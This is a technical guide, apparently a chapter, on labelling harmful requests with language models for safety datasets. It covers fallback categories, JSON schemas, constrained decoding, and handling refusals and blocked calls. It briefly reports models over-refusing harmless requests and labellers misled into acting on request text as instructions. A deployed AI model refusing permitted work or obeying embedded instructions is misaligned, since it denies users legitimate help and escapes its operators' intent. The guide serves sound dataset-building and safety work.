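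These reasons cover two of the four meanings, the harmless request and the one that is hard to judge. But the prompt required GPT-4o to choose "Other" whenever no category applied, so harmful requests outside the eight categories went there too. For example, the definitions don't mention unqualified medical or legal advice. PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the sources, has categories for public health and national security that have no direct counterpart among the eight. STAR-1 probably lost some clearly harmful requests only because its taxonomy had no category for them.

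Dropping "Other" also did not necessarily remove all the harmless instructions. The task was to pick the categories that applied, not to judge whether the instruction was harmful, and the definition of self-harm includes content "discussing" suicide. A student's question about suicide statistics fits that definition, so it could have stayed in the pool.

The paper doesn't report how many instructions were labeled "Other". It gives the size of the pool as about 41,000 both before and after this step. If both figures are accurate to the nearest thousand, the team dropped at most about 460 instructions, or 1.1%. But the second figure may repeat the first rather than reflect a new count.

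Losing the "Other" instructions hardly mattered for STAR-1 itself, because the team had plenty of others to choose from. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a response to each remaining instruction, GPT-4o scored the responses, and the team kept only 1,000 instructions. But models trained on STAR-1 refused too many harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous. To correct this, Wang, Tu and colleagues had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the 1,000 harmful requests, and 915 passed their checks. Adding these raised the average score for not refusing harmless requests from 68.9% to 78.1% in two models, but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. The discarded "Other" instructions may have already included some harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

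Copying the procedure would be a bigger problem for a benchmark builder, because a benchmark is supposed to represent a range of harms. Any category missing from the taxonomy would also be missing from the scores, and nothing would show that the source data had contained it.

### Whether models choose the fallback when they should

Experiments on multiple-choice questions give some idea of how often a labeller will put a request in the wrong category even when the prompt allows it to choose none. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct answer from 1,118 ten-answer mathematics questions. They told the models to abstain if no listed answer was valid and warned that they would lose a point for a wrong choice. The models still picked a wrong answer in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. The rate was 11.6% for GPT-5 and 20.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

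Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of this. On questions that a model had answered correctly every time before the correct answer was deleted, the rates of choosing a wrong answer were only slightly lower, ranging from 8.6% to 45.5%. Mathematics may also be easier than other subjects, because a model can work out the answer and see that it isn't on the list. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong answer 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics. The two sets also differ in other ways, including the number of answers offered, so the gap can't be attributed to subject alone. But sorting requests by harm is more like the mixed questions than like mathematics, since a labeller can nearly always find some resemblance between a request and a category.

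Kim and Jung also varied the prompt. Telling models explicitly that there might be no valid answer helped a great deal. On questions Gemini 3.0 Flash had reliably solved, its rate of wrong choices fell from 31.2% with only the penalty to 9.1% with the explicit instruction. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points made almost no difference for any model. Labelling prompts should therefore include an explicit statement that some requests fit no category, but they don't need warnings about penalties for mistakes.

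Offering a "None of the above" option seems to do little harm when another answer is correct. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on general knowledge questions. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% when "None of the above" replaced the correct answer, but barely changed when it replaced a wrong one. The option's wording also mattered. When no other answer was right, GPT-4o mini chose the option 37.6% of the time if it read "Answer not found" and 49.4% if it said that none of the options was correct. All these models are now old, and the exact rates will have changed.

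A fallback category with no explanation can fail almost completely. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), Meher had six models classify 2,000 terrorist incidents using a list of nine attack types. One of the nine was "Unknown", which accounts for about a tenth of incidents in the full test data. The three commercial models had F1 scores between 0.03 and 0.09 on "Unknown", although Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.95 on bombings. Two small models trained on the database's own labels scored 0.61 and 0.65 on "Unknown". Their training data included thousands of examples of how the human coders used the label, while the commercial models had only the label itself.

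Results are much better when off-topic texts are easy to recognise and the prompt describes the option. Löwe and Silcock sorted 5,500 requests to a virtual assistant, 1,000 of which matched none of its 150 functions. Their prompt defined "Out of scope" as "genuinely outside the taxonomy, not just a poor fit". The classifier correctly put 891 of the 1,000 in that category and wrongly put 96 of the other 4,500 there. Rodrigues and Vas report a similar recall of 85.6% for Claude Haiku without any training examples in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026).

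Even error rates this low can fill much of the fallback with misplaced requests when few requests belong there. Löwe and Silcock's classifier wrongly rejected 2.1% of the requests that had a function. If a labeller had the same error rates on 10,000 harmful requests, of which only 200 fit no category, it would correctly place 178 of the 200 in the fallback and wrongly add about 209 of the other 9,800. More than half of the requests in the fallback would then belong in a named category.

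Some of these errors come from the definitions. One customer asked how to unfreeze a bank account, but the definition of the matching category covered only questions about why an account was frozen. The classifier followed the wording and answered "Out of scope". It would be better to rewrite that definition than to change the model.

### Defining the fallback

Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, show how much a fallback category's definition can matter. They used Llama 3.3 70B to sort news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. The codebook defined "Other" mainly by exclusion, as events that were hard to categorise or didn't fit elsewhere, and "Other" had the lowest F1 of the twelve. The model found only 42% of the true "Other" reports in the development sample and labelled another 30% as assassinations. It also put reports from other categories, such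 as riots, in "Other".

The revised definition allowed "Other" when the report said too little about the attacker and the target or when the event lay outside all the named categories, and ruled it out wherever a named category plausibly applied. A second change limited assassination to reports indicating that someone had singled out the victim. On reports not used in the revision, F1 for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. F1 for riots also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although its definition had not changed. The revised "Other" still combines two of the four meanings, so a researcher looking for gaps in the taxonomy would have to separate the vague reports from the unlisted events by hand.

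Tai and Li found a different fault in a codebook for statements about European summits. Its fallback category, "Descriptive", was for statements that gave nobody credit or blame, but one rule also sent it statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do. Of 70 development statements that the model labelled descriptive, 29 actually assigned credit or blame. Correcting the rule improved F1 for all three named categories on new data. F1 for "Descriptive" fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605, so anyone judging the correction by that score alone would have rejected a useful change.

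Offering fewer options can also improve agreement between labellers. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, allowed only two labels because adding "mixed" and "unclear" in a pilot had lowered agreement, mostly through disagreement over "mixed". Each extra option gives labellers another boundary to disagree about. But removing an option doesn't make the requests clearer. Two labellers who are both unsure about a request may make the same arbitrary choice, which still counts as agreement.

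Rules for mixed cases can raise agreement without hiding those cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 models repeated a classification task with clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models also agreed more closely with the people, although two small models did worse with the longer instructions. The study made all these changes at once, so how much the guidance on mixed cases contributed is unknown.

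A "mixed" label is usually unnecessary for harmful requests, because multi-label sorting or a rule for overlapping categories already covers requests that fit more than one. The "harmless", "harmful, not listed" and "too unclear to judge" labels are worth keeping because each leads to a different action.

### Auditing the fallback

Suppose a labeller has sorted 6,000 requests from three source datasets, using a prompt with a single fallback category, "Other". The builder should first calculate the share of requests labelled "Other" in each dataset.

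| Source | Requests | In "Other" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 90 | 3% |
| B | 1,800 | 54 | 3% |
| C | 1,200 | 216 | 18% |
| Total | 6,000 | 360 | 6% |

The share of requests that fit no category is six times as high in source C as in the other sources, although it is only 6% overall. Löwe and Silcock don't normally accept a taxonomy until more than 85% of unseen texts fit one of its categories. The pool as a whole would pass this test with 94%, but source C would fail with 82%. A high share in one source may mean that it contains a harm missing from the taxonomy, that many of its requests are harmless, or that its unusual style confuses the labeller.

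To find out which explanation is right, the builder randomly draws 80 of the 216 requests from C and 40 of the 144 from A and B together. A person reads each one and decides why it is in "Other". The last column shows the results scaled up from the two samples to all 360 requests.

| What the reader finds | C (80 read) | A and B (40 read) | Estimate for all 360 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 20 | 18 | 119 |
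| Harmful, dangerous medical advice | 36 | 4 | 112 |
| Too unclear to judge | 8 | 6 | 43 |
| Fits a listed category | 16 | 12 | 86 |

Deleting all of "Other" would remove about 198 usable harmful requests, more than half of the 360. Forcing every request into a listed category would put about 119 harmless ones into the dataset. It is better to remove the harmless requests, send the unclear ones to a person and relabel those that fit a listed category. The builder has read only 120 of the 360, so this means running the remaining 240 through a prompt that separates the four meanings of "Other".

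For the 86 requests that fit a listed category, the builder should also find out why the labeller missed them. Tai and Li read five examples of each common error, and up to ten if the cause is still unclear. They change a definition only when the same fault in its wording explains most of the examples. Rewriting a clear definition that the labeller ignored is unlikely to help.

The remaining cluster is the medical requests. A cluster deserves its own category if the dataset is meant to cover that kind of harm, there are enough requests to use, and someone can define what belongs in it. If the builder wants 50 requests per category, the estimated 112 is plenty. The estimate is uncertain, but source C alone probably contributes between about 80 and 115, allowing for sampling error. The definition might cover requests for doses, diagnoses or treatments that could injure someone if followed without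 a doctor, and exclude general questions about how a drug works.

Löwe and Silcock describe a cluster that passed such a test. Their draft taxonomy for bank customers' questions had categories for forgotten PINs, blocked PINs and first PINs, but none for changing a PIN that worked. A search found 40 questions of this kind, so the system added a category. The new category ended up with 34 questions, all correctly assigned.

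A large cluster can still be a bad category. In a collection of online discussions, the same system found a broad category for American politics and split it into three. It couldn't tell two of the three apart on new texts, so it merged those two again. The resulting category was the second largest in the taxonomy, with 1,314 posts, but only a third of them came from the discussion group it most resembled. It still covered whatever the more specific categories left over, so it functioned as another "Other" category despite its more informative name.

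Merging small clusters can hide real topics. The system merged questions about two blockchain platforms into a broader category because few texts appeared under either. The platforms were the subject of 19 and 15 questions, but more than half of those questions didn't name the platform. For a rare and serious harm, such as help with making a biological weapon, a builder may reasonably keep a category with very few requests and write or collect more.

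After adding a category, the builder should relabel the whole pool, not just the fallback. The model had put some of the questions about changing a PIN in the nearest PIN category, with a confidence of 2 or 3, rather than under "none". In the example, the model has probably put some requests for dangerous medical advice under self-harm or criminal behaviour. If relabelling all 6,000 requests finds 150 medical ones and 110 of them came from "Other", the remaining 40 had been in named categories, so the counts for those categories were too high. The builder can then recalculate the fallback's share for each source and read a new sample from any source where it is still high, along with some of the requests in named categories that the model labelled with the least confidence.

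## Choosing an output format and enforcing it

A program has to extract the label from each reply, so the builder needs to choose a format for the replies. The format determines what the labeller can record, whether it can reason before it answers, and what can go wrong when the program reads the reply.

### From a single letter to a marked line

The shortest format is a single word, letter or number. In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of captions and images for making image generators safer. They had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, read each machine-written caption and reply with "a" for safe or "b" for unsafe. Such a reply takes little compute to generate and is easy to read, but it cannot record doubt or a second label.

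The team compared its captions with those in other datasets by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo several captions at once and asking for a list of values in the same order. Matching labels to texts by position is risky. If the model skips the third of 20 captions, captions 3 to 19 each get the next caption's label and caption 20 gets none. Counting the values reveals the error, unless the model also repeats a value. It is safer to give every request an ID and have the labeller return it with the label.

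A multi-label reply can be a list of names separated by commas. Poppi and colleagues used this format to sort 578 harmful concepts into 28 categories with short names such as "theft" and "slurs". The format fails when a category name itself contains commas. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) defines a category called "Sexual Misconduct, Exploitation, and Infidelity", which a program that splits text at commas would read as three unknown categories.

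Other labellers return one marked line, which a program can find even if the model adds more text. The SORRY-Bench prompt specified a category number after a fixed tag. The classifiers in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) return the word "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes and scores.

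A labeller may rarely give a request more than one label, even when the format allows several. Llama Guard 3, which labelled the training data for those classifiers, was allowed to list every category that a request violated. In the part of the data licensed for commercial use, it gave two categories to only 13 of 25,997 unsafe requests.

### Starting the labeller's reply

A model asked for a single letter may still begin with a polite sentence or refuse. Poppi and colleagues tried to prevent both by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply themselves. They inserted "Sure, the letter is:" directly after the marker that opens the model's turn, and Llama continued as if it had written those words. When Llama sorted concepts, they used "Sure, the categories are:" instead.

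Prefilling works because the model generates each word based on the text before it, and a letter is much more likely than an apology after "the letter is:". The model can still produce something else, so the program has to check the reply. Prefilling also requires developers to write the start of the model's reply, which they can do with open models but not with every hosted service.

When the reply is prefilled so that a letter must come next, a model that would have refused or asked for context has to give a letter anyway, and it can't reason first. In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, the caption labels matched the majority view of three people 86% of the time. There was no comparison with replies that weren't prefilled, so it is unclear whether prefilling helped or hurt. A builder who wants reasoning can start the reply with "Reasoning:" instead.

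### Free reasoning followed by JSON

Many labelling prompts specify JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Zhang and colleagues, who trained models to follow customised safety rules, asked GPT-4o for free-form reasoning followed by one line of JSON. They defined eight categories, the last of which was "Other Harms", and told GPT-4o to consider each one independently. It was to mark a category true if the request was likely to draw a harmful response of that kind, and false if such a response was possible but unlikely.

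GPT-4o first explains its decision on every category with reference to the definition, and then gives all eight answers on the final line. For the SORRY-Bench request about burglary and stolen passwords, that line might contain these four fields among others:

```json
{"Financial Crime and Theft": true, "Violence": false, "Privacy Violations": true, "Other Harms": false}
```

If each category has its own field, a program can detect when the labeller skips one. In a comma-separated list, however, the absence of "privacy" could mean that the labeller rejected the category or forgot it. The project also needed to allow several labels per request, because some prompts in its test set, such as prompt 50, involve both financial crime and violence.

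The format separates harmless requests, for which all eight fields are false, from harmful ones that fit no named category, for which "Other Harms" is true. But it has no way to mark requests that are too unclear to judge. Most of these will get the same output as harmless ones, because harm that is merely possible counts as false.

The sample answer in the prompt has every field set to false. This avoids favouring any one category, but it could make the labeller answer "false" too often. Anyone who copies the prompt should also try a sample answer with some true values.

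### How constrained decoding works

A model prompted to return JSON may still misspell a field or leave out a bracket. Constrained decoding prevents such errors as the model writes. The builder supplies a schema, which formally describes the fields and the values they may contain, and software converts it into a grammar. The grammar determines what may come next at each point in the output. After the field name "confidence", for example, it might allow only a digit from 1 to 5.

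A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it knows. The software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1, and the model chooses from these. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula equivalent to

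*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / *Z* if token *t* is allowed, and *p*′(*t*) = 0 if it is not,

where *p*(*t*) is the model's own probability for the token, given the text so far, and *Z* is the total probability of all allowed tokens.

Suppose a taxonomy contains only self-harm, violence, privacy and fraud, and the labeller has to classify the request about giving an antidepressant to a six-year-old. The numbers below are invented, and each category name counts as one token.

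| Possible label | Model's probability | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.80 | No | 0 |
| Self-harm | 0.12 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Violence | 0.05 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Privacy | 0.02 | Yes | 0.10 |
| Fraud | 0.01 | Yes | 0.05 |

The allowed labels have a total probability of 0.20, so self-harm rises from 0.12 to 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. The most likely output is therefore valid but wrong, and it doesn't show that the model gave a probability of 0.80 to answers outside the list.

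Adding a fallback category to the schema prevents this only if the prompt also describes the category well enough for the model to give it the highest probability. The software redistributes the probability of disallowed labels in proportion to what each allowed label already had, whatever the labels mean. If the schema allowed "not listed" but the prompt didn't explain it, the model might give 0.76 to medical advice, which the schema doesn't allow, 0.12 to self-harm and only 0.04 to "not listed". The allowed labels would total 0.24, so self-harm would be chosen most often, with 0.12 / 0.24 = 50%, against 17% for "not listed".

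Category names that begin with the same word can cause another error, because the software checks only one token at a time. Suppose the allowed labels are "illegal weapons" and "fraud", and the request asks for a free copy of a copyrighted film. The model gives 60% probability to "illegal downloads", 5% to "illegal weapons" and 35% to "fraud". The grammar allows "illegal" as the first token, which has a probability of 65%, but then forbids "downloads" and leaves only "weapons". The labeller therefore chooses "illegal weapons" 65% of the time, although the model gave "fraud" seven times the probability of that label.

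*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes methods that aim to rescale the probabilities of complete valid outputs instead. In this example, fraud would get a probability of 0.35 / 0.40 = 87.5%. Doing this exactly is impractical for long outputs, but a builder can avoid the problem by choosing category names that start with different words.

Constrained decoding can also make a labeller more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, for the same prompt, reasoning and expected format, constrained decoding never lowers the probability of the correct answer as long as the schema allows that answer. The formula divides that probability by *Z*, which is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller. If a model gives the right label a probability of 0.60 and spreads 0.20 over invented or misspelt names, masking those names raises the right label's probability to 0.75. The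 guarantee doesn't cover the antidepressant request, because the right answer isn't on the list.

A schema guarantees that an output has the right format, but not that its values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures both by having models fill JSON fields with information from source material. All 21 models passed its JSON checks more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. In a smaller test with three models and 115 audio items, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

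### The 2024 study of strict formats

Many builders worry that a strict format makes the model less accurate. Much of this concern goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku. It compared free text, a request for a format such as JSON, "JSON mode" (a setting that ensures valid JSON), and a two-step method in which the model answered in free text and then converted its answer. It used nine prompt variants to reduce the influence of wording.

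On the three tasks that required reasoning, the models generally did worse with stricter formats. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the models answered in free text, in JSON of any shape, or in JSON with fields the prompt specified. The last column gives the share of JSON replies that couldn't be parsed.

| Model | Free text | Any JSON | JSON with specified fields | Parse failures |
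|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.03% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% | 60.07% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% | 0.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% | 22.75% |

Tam and colleagues argue that parse failures are not the main reason for the losses. That is clearly true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which lost 27 points with almost no parse failures. But for Claude and Llama, the failure rates are nearly as large as the losses, so much of their losses on this task probably came from badly formatted answers rather than worse reasoning.

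In classification, by contrast, JSON mode was competitive on most of the four tasks and sometimes the best method. The tasks included choosing one of 49 diseases, where JSON mode greatly improved Gemini's results, and sorting financial texts into five categories. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps by restricting the possible answers. That explanation is uncertain, because they describe the setting as ensuring only valid JSON, which could still contain a disease that isn't on the list. Still, sorting requests by harm is more like these tasks than like mathematics, so the study is weaker evidence against JSON labels than its reputation suggests.

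The main published reply is *Say What You Mean* by Will Kurt of .txt, a company that sells software for constrained decoding. Kurt objects that the study used different prompts for free text and for JSON. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and constrained output scored slightly higher than unconstrained output on each (78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%).

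The criticism of the prompts is convincing, but the new results show only that constraints don't always reduce performance. The second task had 150 questions, so a four-point lead is only six questions. Tam and colleagues had also found smaller losses when they tested GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema. With the schema, the model scored 91.7% on GSM8K, compared with 94.6% in free text, and it scored slightly higher than in free text on one of the other two tasks.

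### Tests on newer models

Later studies differ on whether performance drops because the prompt asks for a format or because the format is enforced. Lee and colleagues tested ten models on mathematics, science and logic problems in four formats. Among the six open models, 39 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect. In 36 of them, the effect was already present when the prompt only asked for the format. Asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6.

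Three newer commercial models lost little or nothing when JSON was enforced. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored between 0.4 and 7.6 points higher than in free text, depending on the task. GPT-5.4 nano ranged from 2.0 points lower to 4.4 points higher, but it lost 59.4 points in mathematics when XML was enforced instead. A builder who enforces a format should therefore choose JSON unless testing shows that another format works better.

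*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three open models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing a grammar lowered it by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. An early accuracy of only 27.2% for Qwen was caused by cut-off reasoning, not JSON. Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when both used the same prompt and expected format. When they applied it only to the final answer on a letter puzzle, six models gained 2.8 to 5.8 points.

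The disagreement may come partly from which text the grammar controls. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't apply when the grammar also shapes the reasoning. The prompt matters too. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs*, one developer's test, Gemini scored 97.15% in free text on a puzzle about swapped objects but only 86.18% with schema enforcement alone. Very long format instructions can also reduce accuracy. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o mini solved 51% of hard mathematics problems in JSON mode, but only 34% when the prompt contained 1,774 characters of JSON instructions.

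The most reliable remedy is to let the model reason before the format applies. In *Capacity, Not Format*, formatting the answer afterwards recovered 80% of the lost accuracy for Claude Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o mini. Lee and colleagues recovered most of it with a second call or with a model's built-in thinking mode. A single call can also handle both reasoning and formatting. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, after which the grammar applies. Using this method with the prompt by Zhang and colleagues would keep the prompt's free reasoning and guarantee the format of the final line.

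None of these studies sorted requests by harm, a task that usually takes less reasoning than competition mathematics. A recent commercial model will probably label about as well with an enforced schema as without one, if the prompt also describes the fields. With a small open model, it is worth testing both options on a few hundred requests with gold labels before choosing.

### Why the reasoning must come first

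A model writes from left to right, so each token can depend only on the text before it. If the label comes first, the model generates it from the request alone and then writes a reason to fit. For the text message in which a bank asks customers for their PIN, a labeller that starts with "privacy" will probably then explain why the message threatens privacy. If it writes its reasoning first, it can identify that the sender is only pretending to be a bank and output "fraud".

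Tam and colleagues found that, on a task of joining the last letters of several names, every GPT-3.5 Turbo reply in JSON mode put the answer before the reason. The model therefore answered without any reasoning, which helps explain its poor score.

Software can change the order of the fields without the builder noticing. In the PyData Global talk *Let Me Structure Freely?* (2025), Khan Academy traced some of the problems with its AI tutor's structured output to the ordering of dictionaries, the Python data type that usually holds the fields. The talk also compares frameworks, which handle structured replies differently. Reading a few raw replies is a good way to check that the reasoning comes first.

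Field order matters less for models that think before they write the visible reply, because the label can draw on that thinking. With these models, a builder can leave out the reasoning field to save tokens, or keep it as a short explanation for people who check the labels.

### A schema for labelling requests

The schema below is for multi-label sorting with a small taxonomy.

```json
{
  "type": "object",
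  "properties": {
    "reasoning": {"type": "string"},
    "categories": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["violence", "fraud", "hacking", "privacy",
                 "self_harm_and_eating_disorders"]
      }
    },
    "fallback_reason": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["not_needed", "harmless", "harmful_not_listed", "too_unclear"]
    },
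    "confidence": {"type": "integer", "enum": [1, 2, 3, 4, 5]}
  },
  "required": ["reasoning", "categories", "fallback_reason", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The reasoning field comes first so that it can inform the label. The prompt should ask for only two or three sentences that refer to the definitions, because a long explanation may use up the token limit before the labeller writes the categories.

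The categories field is a list, so a request can have several labels or none. Its values must come from an enumeration, the fixed set of names after "enum", so the model can't invent categories or return variants such as "cyber-fraud". The names start with different words to avoid the "illegal weapons" error. If each request gets exactly one label, a single value can replace the list. With eight or so categories, true/false fields like those of Zhang and colleagues are a good alternative, because the model must decide on each category. With 44 categories, these fields would make every reply long.

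The fallback reason field replaces a single "Other" category. The labeller sets it to "not_needed" when at least one category fits. Without this field, an empty category list could mean that the request is harmless, unlisted or unclear.

The confidence score records doubt separately, as in Löwe and Silcock's system. It comes last because it should describe the labels already chosen. The prompt should explain what the scores mean. The score is not a probability, so a builder has to check against gold labels whether low-scoring answers are wrong more often.

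The last two lines of the schema make every field required and forbid extra ones. Without those lines, the labeller could leave out the confidence score or add a category under a field name that isn't in the schema.

### What providers guarantee

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer modes that enforce a JSON schema. *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, reports that the providers convert the schema into a grammar and guarantee output that conforms to it. Each supports only part of the JSON Schema standard, so a provider may reject a schema that uses other features. *ExtractBench* also reports that accuracy could fall when the model filled in a long and complex schema, but the four fields above are unlikely to cause this.

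The guarantee that a reply will follow the schema doesn't cover refusals or replies that hit the token limit. When OpenAI introduced its structured output mode in 2024, it put refusals in a separate field and gave cut-off replies the finish reason "length". Anthropic's API uses the stop reasons "refusal" and "max_tokens". A program should check for these signals before it looks for a label, since a refusal may not follow the schema and a cut-off reply usually isn't complete JSON.

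A classification system should check that every reply is valid, even when the output format is enforced. In the audio test of *The Structured Output Benchmark*, enforcement raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies that passed the JSON checks from 86.0% to 95.6%, but for GPT-5.4 the share fell from 86.9% to 80.8%.

When a grammar constrains a model's output, the model may have no separate way to refuse. It can write "I can't help with this" in the reasoning field, but it still has to fill in the remaining fields. The program then receives a valid label even though the model declined the task, so it should also search the reasoning for refusals.

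### Checking what the schema cannot

The example schema allows some contradictory combinations. A labeller could return "harmless" with "fraud", because each value is valid in its own field. A few lines of code can check the two fields together.

| Categories | Fallback reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | "not_needed" | Accept |
| One or more | Any other value | Reject as contradictory |
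| None | "not_needed" | Reject as incomplete |
| None | Any other value | Accept |

The full JSON Schema standard can express rules that forbid contradictory combinations, such as "harmless" with "fraud", but a provider's version may not support them. Such rules can also hide useful information. If the grammar forbids this combination, a labeller that is uncertain between the two will return one of them, and the output will look like any other. If the program instead finds the contradiction afterwards, the builder learns that the request is difficult or that a definition is unclear.

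The same code should check for repeated categories and for IDs that don't match the request. It can't easily detect when the reasoning doesn't support the label, such as when the reasoning points to fraud but the list contains only privacy. A person has to catch those errors, so it helps to read a small sample of accepted replies.

When nothing enforces the format, the code that reads the replies can affect the results as much as the model does. Kurt used three methods to extract answers from a set of recorded Llama 3 8B replies from the 2024 study. A strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, a second language model 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns 61%. The strict pattern rejected correct answers for trivial reasons, such as a hyphen between the letters.

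Parsing too flexibly can also cause errors when the answers are category names. A program that takes the first category it finds will record "This is not fraud but a privacy violation" as fraud. The program should check only the final line or the named field, ignore differences in capital letters and spacing, and otherwise require an exact match. If there is no match, it should record a parse failure instead of picking a category. Comparing the first hundred or so replies with the program's output by hand will reveal most mistakes of either kind.

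## When the labeller returns no usable label

Even with clear definitions and an enforced format, a labeller sometimes returns nothing that a program can record as a category. Dropping those requests or putting them in "Other" distorts the dataset, because unlabelled requests usually differ from the rest.

### How a label goes missing

| What happened | What the log usually shows |
|---|---|
| The labeller refuses | A complete reply without a label, often an apology, or the provider's refusal signal |
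| A filter blocks the call | An error such as HTTP 400 or 403, and no reply from the model |
| The labeller responds to the request | A complete reply, often a long one, containing advice, code or a draft |
| The output is cut off | The stop reason "length" or "max_tokens", and an unfinished reply |
| The program can't parse the output | A complete reply with a misspelt, unlisted or badly formatted label |

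Calls also fail because of timeouts and rate limits, which appear as errors such as HTTP 429 or 503. These failures don't depend on the request's content, so retrying later usually works.

Labeller refusals can be common. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), models asked to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence refused 44% of requests on average, although the prompt explained that researchers were asking. One racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even though the speakers weren't using it as an insult. *Code Red!* (2025) tested language models as classifiers of other models' answers. Gemma 2 models refused when an answer contained illicit material, and some models refused even in JSON mode. Neither study involved sorting harmful requests, and newer models may refuse less.

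Blocked calls are harder to recognise because providers report them in different ways. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, while some GPT-5 refusals arrived as an error 400 that the API documentation didn't mention. DeepSeek sometimes apologised in English but returned an error code when the prompt was in Chinese. *MultiQ&A* (2025) reports 2,293 content-filter failures with GPT-3.5 Turbo, including 1,081 that appeared as an "AttributeError". Python normally raises this error when code tries to read a property that an object lacks, so a researcher could easily mistake these failures for a bug.

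A labeller can fail to return a label because it treats the request as an instruction rather than as text to classify. Given "Write a text from a bank asking customers to reply with their PIN", it might write the message. According to *ASIDE* (2025), models usually have only wording or special markers to distinguish instructions from data in a prompt, and these are not enough. Text inside a request can also mislead the labeller in other ways, including into choosing the wrong label. A reply such as "I can't help with phishing" is ambiguous because the model may be refusing either to label the request or to carry it out.

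Cut-off outputs mainly affect models that reason at length. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) allowed each model 10,000 tokens to decide whether a post broke a rule. The open model gpt-oss-20b still ran out of tokens on 60 posts, 43 of them in the test for rudeness. Many parse failures are easy to prevent by accepting small departures from the requested format. The same study accepted "Response: yes" and answers with extra blank lines, although the prompt had asked only for "yes" or "no".

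A program can detect a missing label without recognising a refusal, but it has to recognise the refusal to record the cause. Dai and colleagues compiled a separate list of refusal phrases for each model by reading its first set of replies. Such a list can miss later refusals that are worded differently. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that a second language model detected refusals better than keywords did. The researchers asked this model twice about each reply and counted a refusal if either answer was yes.

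A model's stated reason for refusing is poor evidence of the cause. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 103 of its 166 refusals, yet it repeated longer texts without refusing. Shortening the articles solved only some of these cases.

### The malicious-code prompt bank

Young and Moody built their prompt bank to separate requests for malicious code from requests for harmful knowledge, such as an explanation of how keyloggers work. They took 3,133 prompts from four datasets: 473 from RMCBench, 320 from MalwareBench, 1,820 from CySecBench and 520 from harmful_behaviors, a set derived from AdvBench. Five models each labelled every prompt "CODE" or "KNOWLEDGE". Two specialised in programming (GPT-5.3-Codex and Qwen3-Coder-Next) and three were general models (GLM-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model received the same definitions and eight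 examples and had to answer in one word. A prompt needed three matching votes to get a final label. After a final quality check, the bank contained 1,554 code prompts, with 388 knowledge prompts for comparison.

The program made up to three attempts at each call, with increasing waits between them. If none produced a readable label, it recorded "ERROR" instead of dropping the prompt. GLM-5 had one error, Qwen3-Coder-Next had two, GPT-5.3-Codex had 234 and Gemini 3 Flash had 430, or 13.7% of the prompts. In all, 645 prompts, about a fifth, had at least one missing label.

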